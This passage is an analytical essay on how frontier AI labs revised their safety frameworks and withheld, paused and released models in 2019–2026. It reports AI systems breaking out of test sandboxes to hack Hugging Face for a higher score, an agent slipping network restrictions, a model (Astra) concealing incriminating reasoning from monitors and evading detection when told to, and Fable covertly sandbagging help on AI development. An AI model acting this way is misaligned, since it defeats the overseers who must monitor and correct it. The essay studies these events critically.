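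The 2024 version also contained a true competitor clause, six months before OpenAI's. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The earlier exception had required an emergency or a rogue state, but an ordinary commercial rival could trigger this one.

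Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic could previously relax a commitment because of its rivals' behavior, but that behavior now determines whether it has a commitment to delay at all.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause development or delay release | Rules may loosen in an extreme emergency |
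| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Use equivalent interim measures, otherwise restrict or pause | Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No unconditional commitment to pause | Delay required only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

Anthropic's 2026 commitments to delay cover two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it must match their precautions and delay until it does.

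The situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one company is careless, falls between these two. Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case. It also has no commitment to delay if it is unsure about its rivals, because both commitments require good evidence. If there are four relevant rivals, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of confirming that each rival's safeguards are strong, the chance that it can confirm all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

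Both commitments apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that was extremely useful for making biological weapons but met neither condition would not qualify. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its rivals do. This promise sets a minimum for the safeguards but does not limit R, which could still rise as models become more capable.

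### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not settle whether models had crossed the thresholds, so they made a weak case for action by the whole industry. Governments had come to favor competitiveness over safety. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the policy required for later models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protecting models from theft by the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

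Ambiguous tests are, if anything, a reason to keep a rule strict. The political climate and the cost of security explain why a company might be unable to keep a promise, or unwilling to pay for keeping it, but they are not evidence of how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic feared that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace, but it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional pause in case a rival's release later raised B enough to justify a looser rule, and did not claim that one already had.

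Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The company had always described the policy as a living document, and a careful reader of the 2024 version would have known that Anthropic might loosen it if a rival was careless. But the critics have the stronger argument on timing. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It therefore doesn't help Anthropic's case much that no pause was yet required.

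GovAI gave the new version a mixed review. The rewrite added some useful duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain how those comparisons affected its decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These duties let outsiders see R and B separately, which few other rules do, but they don't stop Anthropic from taking the risks it explains.

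The later versions have kept this structure. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the outside trust that helps govern the company request external reviews. Version 3.4, the newest in Zhu's collection, took effect on July 8, 2026. It narrowed access to the completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also changed the threshold for automated research again. A model does not cross the new threshold by speeding up research if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools.

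For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would be unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests it has not started. This is sensible while the shortage lasts. If the shortage ended suddenly, the pace could double before new safeguards were ready, unless Anthropic had anticipated the change.

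### The pressure to deny a crossing

Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for such if-then commitments in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, has pointed out a drawback of strict triggers. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model has not crossed it. They can do so without lying, because the tests are ambiguous and people who would have to halt a major project may ask for more evidence before agreeing that a halt is necessary.

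A milder rule could therefore prevent more harm. Suppose a strict rule prevents 10 units of harm each time a company admits crossing a threshold, and a mild rule prevents 4. If the company would admit 90% of crossings under the mild rule, that rule prevents an average of 3.6 units per crossing. The strict rule does better only if the company would admit more than 36% of crossings under it. The dispute is largely about what share of crossings companies would admit under a strict rule, which nobody has measured.

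Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. The company turned on its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, so a firm trigger did not lead it to deny the danger. But it found that it could meet that requirement at reasonable cost, and Karnofsky's argument applies best to thresholds that are expensive to meet.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. A crossing would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had addressed them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for all its later frontier models. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole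 policy containing the threshold. An outsider can't tell whether the requirements that came with a crossing influenced the February judgment, and Karnofsky worries that the staff might not be able to tell either.

A weakness of the argument is that it could justify loosening any rule that is burdensome to follow. Restaurant owners have a reason to hide rats if finding them means closure, so health departments send inspectors and keep closure as a penalty. If the problem is that a developer with a stake in the answer decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, one remedy is to make the consequence milder, and another is to have someone else decide.

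### Rules that companies interpret for themselves

A rule can also loosen while its text stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by leaving out required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

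The text mostly favors the critics. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with High hacking capability is used at large scale inside the company, and that requirement does not mention autonomy. But the risk description beside it refers to models that combine hacking skill with long-range autonomy and could escape the company's controls. A second table, on risks OpenAI is still studying, lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy in models with High capabilities.

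OpenAI's reading also makes the rule depend on an ability the company could not measure well. The framework lists long-range autonomy among the areas that either need more research before anyone can test them rigorously or pose no direct danger themselves. If the requirement applies only to models with this ability, weak tests for it give OpenAI a reason to leave the safeguards out. Because the rule was ambiguous, a more cautious company would have installed the safeguards first and fixed the wording afterward.

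xAI used a numerical threshold, which is harder to reinterpret than a qualitative one. Its December 2025 framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 before release on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. The limit was very lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass.

Even a limit this clear leaves room for argument about how to apply it. A model may lie at different rates when it reasons at length and when it answers immediately, and the limit does not specify which version has to pass. Chance also affects the result. A model whose true rate is 51% has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50% on a test of 1,000 random cases. If the developer may test three separate samples and report the best result, that chance rises to about 60%.

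By June 30, 2026, xAI had removed the limit. Its new framework instead calls for a judgment on whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a margin of safety. Zhu found no explanation from the company. The old limit was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, so xAI may have had a good reason to drop it. But an outsider could have used it to show that xAI had released a model it should have withheld, and can't use the new wording that way.

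### How the revisions fit the three explanations

Better evidence explains some of the changes. Until October 2024, Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It dropped this trigger because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require those safeguards. Companies should make changes like this as they learn which abilities are dangerous.

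The two most important rewrites came when the companies' estimates of danger were rising. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limits had kept them safe until then, and that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low. If evidence had been the main cause of the changes, the rules should have tightened. The companies did strengthen some of the protections on their products during this period, but they loosened other commitments, mostly promises about what they would do with more dangerous models later.

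Competition fits the rewrites better. Anthropic gave it as a reason, and provisions about rivals spread from one company to the next. Anthropic had one in October 2024 and OpenAI had one in April 2025, and Zhu's comparison shows that Google DeepMind added one in September 2025. The companies also read one another's documents, and OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic's and Meta's policies as influences on sections other than its provision about rivals. None of these changes required a rival to have released anything dangerous first. The companies were protecting themselves against a future disadvantage, which in the release rule looks more like a higher tolerance, T, than a response to a higher B.

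Regulation may also explain the loosening. California began requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks in January 2026, which gave them a reason to promise less. Microsoft replaced a stricter voluntary schedule for its reviews with an interval of twelve months, the longest that the European Union's code of practice for AI allows, and said it had made the change to match regulations. Across the industry, however, loosening made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before the California law took effect and 72% afterward.

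Habituation better explains some of the smaller edits. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy and reported four shortfalls. One set of tests was three days late, and the new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In one area the tests were not designed to show that a model was below a threshold by the required factor of six, and the new policy dropped the number. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it covered model theft by fewer kinds of employees.

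NASA's engineers had similarly normalized damage to the O-rings by making each departure from the design the new standard. But Anthropic published its shortfalls and gave reasons that could be right. Rushed tests may be worse than late ones, and no known method could reliably measure the sixfold margin. It also argued that theft by a few insiders would not add much to the dangers the security standard was meant to address.

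Anthropic described its two changes in version 3.1 as minor because neither significantly altered the substance of version 3.0. Most changes from one version to the next are clarifications like these, but version 3.4 no longer contains the commitment to pause that was in the 2023 policy.

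## AI models withheld or paused and then released

Nine months after giving up its unconditional commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI, which had also loosened its rules, paused training twice in 2026 and held back two models. Companies can therefore be more cautious than their written rules require. A company that withholds a model usually names a danger, and if it later releases the model, it usually gives a reason. Outsiders can then compare the danger and the reason with the release rule.

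### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. It declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It immediately published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. On November 5, OpenAI released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

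By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A lack of observed misuse is usually weak evidence of safety, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Spammers, for example, don't tell a company which tool they used. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of noticing any given case of misuse, it had a 35% chance of missing all of ten independent cases.

But it also reported that readers found the model's text convincing, and that outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts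 would come from people.

OpenAI also said it was more inclined to release the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the previous version, released in August. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one released in May. The gain over the May version was more than four times as large as the gain over the August version. Releasing a model in stages gives a company time to learn, but it also makes every step look small, because each release raises the baseline for the next, much as a rival's release would.

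Outsiders also raised the baseline of publicly available models. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. By November, a spammer could already download such a model, so withholding OpenAI's version would have prevented little misuse.

In the release rule, B had clearly risen and the estimate of R had fallen, though on rather weak evidence, so OpenAI could have released GPT-2 without raising T. Many people now remember the episode as a false alarm. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls GPT-2 "quaint, not dangerous" in hindsight and cites the old fears as a reason to doubt Anthropic's call for the option of a global pause. But GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs, and its harmlessness is no evidence about a model that can break into computers. Treating it as evidence is a form of habituation,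 in which one false alarm makes people discount a warning about something else.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 because of its ability to find weaknesses in software. Only a small number of organizations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a program meant to help them strengthen their defenses before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the potential harm as disruption of the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

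Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. On June 9, 63 days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted users. Fable 5 differs in its classifiers, which usually pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

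The main change was therefore in the safeguards, which affect R. Rivals had not obviously raised B, since Anthropic said that Fable outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. Anthropic also did not give the public what it had withheld in April, unrestricted use of the model's hacking skills. If the classifiers work, Anthropic did not need to relax its threshold to release the model.

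It is harder to establish how well the guardrails work. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable when it did because it had become more confident in them. Anthropic and outside testers had attacked the guardrails before the release. The company also said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, but this figure measures inconvenience to users, not protection. If 100 of a million sessions are malicious, a filter that diverts 50,000 might catch all 100 or none.

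The filters were very important because Anthropic was unsure how dangerous the model was without them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also admitted its precautions were imperfect.

Fable's safeguards started to change soon after launch. At first, the model deliberately gave worse help with building advanced AI and did not tell users. Developers were furious, and Anthropic kept the restriction but quickly switched to refusing such requests openly or passing them to the weaker model.

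Anthropic also expected Fable to divert fewer harmless requests as the company improved the filters. This goal is reasonable, but complaints about filters come mostly from customers whose harmless work was blocked, because criminals who get useful help don't report it. If Anthropic loosens the filters slightly after each round of complaints, R could rise to its earlier level without another release decision. Comparing each new filter with the one used in June, as well as with the previous one, would reveal this.

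### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's framework. A model at that level can attack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps), according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

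Criminals might use Astra, but a model with its skills could also do damage on its own initiative, even inside the company. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that models could do this kind of damage in practice.

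OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It never suggested withholding Astra permanently, and within days OpenAI said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model had scored 100% on an existing test of hacking skill, so staff built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to selected organizations and then to paying customers. A small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later to more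 people doing defensive work.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its restrictions | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| Warnings about serious misbehavior on more than 54,000 internal tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
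| How easily staff could monitor it | – | Less easily than Sol |

Sol went along with 41% of the forbidden requests and Astra with 8.5%, a nearly fivefold improvement. But Astra was also much better at hacking. If each successful misuse of Astra did ten times as much harm as one of Sol, the harm from these requests would still about double. OpenAI had other defenses, including classifiers outside the model and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the actual change in R could have been better than this. The refusal rates alone don't show that Astra was safer to release than Sol.

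In the second test, OpenAI turned off its usual product safeguards and tempted the models to repeat the Hugging Face break-in. Astra never tried to. Even if OpenAI ran 100 such tests, the rule of three means that Astra could still attempt a break-in about 3% of the time in similar conditions. This is weak assurance for a model that customers will use for a huge number of tasks, though few will be as tempting.

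The worst result was that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which staff and automated monitors read for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on the day of release. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes did. The company said it took the trend seriously and that Astra was nevertheless less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

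This also makes the drop in warnings harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 90 of them. If Astra triggered only 45 warnings, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved in 100 and been caught half as often. The other tests support the first explanation, because they recorded Astra's actions as well as what it wrote about its reasons.

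Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI used to justify the release, so accepting a decline in its effectiveness resembles NASA's acceptance of slight damage to its O-rings. If monitors catch 95% of serious misbehavior and the rate falls by five percentage points with each new model, they will catch only 65% after six models, even though each drop was small. Unlike NASA, OpenAI announced the decline publicly at launch. If the next model is even harder to monitor, OpenAI's response will show whether it is learning from the problem or getting used to it.

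OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had promised to let government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model's capabilities, but its framework leaves the final decision to its own leadership. It announced its conclusion while a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way and published the detailed test report only at launch. Outside experts therefore had two days to raise objections, based only on a summary, before customers began using the model.

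Evidence first raised OpenAI's estimate of R in the release rule, and safeguards then lowered R by an unknown amount. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the release depended on a rise in B. The company may also have accepted more risk than it did with Sol, but its standard contains no number that would show whether T rose.

### Four pauses in one year

Astra's delay overlapped with a pause that the Hugging Face incident had caused. In that incident, OpenAI's models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a higher score on a hacking test, with no criminal directing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

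OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But the models were dangerous before the company had made them into products, so a rule that applies only at release would have missed the problem. OpenAI had also concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

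The company responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. It moved risky work into better-isolated environments and extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had stronger evidence that the model would behave as intended (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and resumed that run on August 28.

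One of the new procedures requires staff to pause an activity if a serious alert goes off and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the burden of proof that contributed to the Challenger disaster, when managers expected the engineers who objected to the launch to prove that it was unsafe. OpenAI did not adopt a similar default for releasing models to the public.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent assigned to search for information got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company had also found that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

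OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the one in July, but it still stopped training and testing its newest models, along with internal uses that involved tools. It also abandoned the training run in which the incident had happened and planned a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

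The second pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. More than three weeks later, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened security and cut off internet access while training its most advanced models.

In August, Anthropic had argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its own models had also reached real computer systems. It traced them to outside testing partners that had not isolated the models properly. The rate was low, about one incident in 47,000 runs, but developers run enough tests for it to produce several incidents. Anthropic moved about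 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused some training it considered inessential.

In late November Anthropic went further, making two separate decisions that some news reports treated as one. It delayed the first and largest stage of its next model's training from November to January. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

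| Pause | What prompted it | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training, summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI, training and testing, September | An agent escaped its network restrictions | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" | September 20 to October 1 |
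| Anthropic, training, November | No incident, but a higher standard for the next generation | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, general release, November | Classifiers below the standard it wanted for stronger models | Better classifiers | No end date announced |

In all four cases, the company that paused also judged whether it had met the condition for resuming. None of the conditions included a published number. Three days after announcing its September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had stopped, but said it was still working toward full safety cases.

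An outsider therefore could not have predicted when any of these pauses would end, or shown that one had ended too early. The US funding pause of 2014 had a clearer condition for ending, the adoption of a new policy, but meeting it did not require anyone to show that the research was safe. OpenAI and Anthropic did tie their conditions to safeguards.

In the first two pauses, OpenAI tightened its practices after bad news, as the better-evidence view predicts. The pauses fit the habituation view poorly, because a company getting used to such incidents would have treated September's milder one as acceptable compared with July's. Competition also explains them poorly, since OpenAI slowed down in the summer while its closest rival said it had no need to.

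Anthropic's hold on releases also looks like learning. In June the company was confident that its classifiers made Fable 5 safe enough for the public. By November it had found that they were not good enough for stronger models, and it stopped releasing them. Safeguards that lower R enough for one model may not do so for its successor, and a developer that keeps testing them will sometimes have to report that they are inadequate.

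### Better safeguards or convenient timing

The developers say they waited until they had better protections and then released their models. They can point to real changes, such as Fable's classifiers and Astra's higher refusal rate. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

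The later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports this account. On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing the first Astra, OpenAI held back the new version because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was concerned about unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The delay shows that the company does not always declare its safeguards sufficient when it has a product to sell.

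The argument that commercial timing decided the releases rests largely on their dates. Anthropic released Fable just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and charged twice as much for it as for its previous leading model. OpenAI released Astra in a week when Anthropic, Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI was also counting on sales to companies that want protection from hackers, which Fortune (2026) described as a critical source of revenue, so Astra's dangerous skill was part of what it was selling.

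Delays can also be convenient. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and the price rose about 7% when the market next opened. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, but it is poor evidence that they welcomed caution, because rumors had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

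*Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who suspected that Anthropic stressed the danger of its Mythos models to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology. The article itself treats it as reasonable to split the model into a restricted version and a guarded one. If Anthropic did exaggerate in April, its initial estimate of R was too high, and part of the apparent improvement by June was not real. Fouchier's account of his flu virus raised the same suspicion.

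Large AI companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any release will fall near some commercial event, so dates alone can't show whether a company released a model for commercial reasons or because its safeguards were ready. Both explanations can also be true. Suppose that a company needs 60 days to build adequate safeguards with 100 engineers and 120 days with 50. If it is preparing to sell shares, it may assign 100, release the model after 60 days and truthfully say that it waited until the safeguards were ready. Its commercial interest would have sped up the work without lowering the standard. That interest becomes a reason for distrust when nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards were adequate on day 60.

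The evidence that safeguards improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved enough. For Fable and Astra, the companies changed their products in ways that should have lowered R, which is more than the US government could show when it lifted its funding pause in 2017. But both companies chose the tests, interpreted the results and had a great deal of money at stake.

Competition is more visible in how short the pauses were. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it by pausing that long. The same delay may still be short relative to the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company is still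 racing toward superintelligence while trying to lead on safety.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that a responsible company at the front can lead others to adopt safer practices. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turn down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

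Anthropic evidently thinks that much more caution would be worthwhile if its rivals had to be equally cautious. Amodei proposed that the law should make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, though this wait may be shorter partly because it is an experiment. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta made a similar point when they asked the US government to help create a way to slow the whole field, as Fortune (2026) reported.

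## Release rules that would counter each cause

Slowing the whole AI field would require someone with power over every developer. The US government has some of this kind of power over biology researchers because it funds much of their work. Its record in biology is a useful guide to rules for AI only where the two fields are alike.

### How far the biological record carries over

| | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
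|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Mainly the public agency that pays for the work | The company that will sell the model |
| What refusing costs the decision-maker | Little, because it can fund something else | Revenue, and perhaps its lead |
| Whether anyone can undo a release | No, once a paper is out | No for open weights, but a company can withdraw a model it hosts |
| How fast the hazard changes | Slowly, because a stored pathogen stays much the same | Every few months, with each new model |
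| Who escapes the rules | Many privately funded and foreign laboratories | Developers with weak rules or none, and those abroad |

Who bears the cost of refusing matters most. When the NIH turns down a dangerous project, it can spend the money on a safer one, and the scientist who applied bears the loss. A company that delays a model worth $50 million a month for three months loses $150 million itself. The fact that the government has tightened its rules since 2020 is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will tighten theirs. The voluntary H5N1 moratorium is a closer parallel, because researchers declared it over when they judged that the conditions for resuming their own work had been met.

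AI developers do have one advantage, which is that they can withdraw a model they host. If a hosted model causes one unit of harm a month and its developer notices after three months, the developer can limit the harm to three units. If it had published the weights, people might use the model for five years and cause 60 units. A developer can therefore justify hosting a model with much less evidence of safety than it would need to publish the weights. But the developer has to notice the harm, and it can't withdraw copies made from stolen weights.

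AI also develops too quickly for some methods that work in biology. The P3CO reviewers considered four projects in about seven years. By Zhu's count, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. A model may be obsolete before a year-long review ends, so rules for AI need tests and procedures that remain useful after any one model is replaced.

The drafting mistakes in gain-of-function policy apply most directly to AI, because they don't depend on who loses money. Officials never defined "reasonably anticipated", EcoHealth's growth limit came with no agreed way to measure growth, and the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it for review. AI frameworks have versions of all three problems.

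### What developers already have to do

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes the most specific duties in the United States. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that large developers must publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

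The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", as a California Assembly committee analysis described while the bill was pending. In effect, this fixes part of the baseline, B, because a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same dangerous information but not to a rival's chatbot.

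The law does not say how much risk is acceptable. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

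The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the code or by other means. Companies that sign the code must create, follow and update a framework meant to keep systemic risks "acceptable", and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. These powers are much stronger than a $1 million fine, but the developer still writes the first definition of "acceptable".

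A developer can also keep its strictest promises outside the scope of these laws. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, that framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stay in Anthropic's voluntary policy. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in California and Europe in May 2026, and says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If the legal duties apply only to the separate documents, a company can rewrite its stricter promises without having to justify the change to the state.

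Federal arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the framework for these reviews was confidential. If the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have relaxed it.

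The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it asks each company for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

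The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also has its own internal standards, so the six companies could each pass a different audit.

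### Writing the conditions in advance

Someone who already wants to relax a rule can usually find a reason in whatever results arrive. One remedy is to write down, before any results exist, which results would loosen the rule and which would tighten it.

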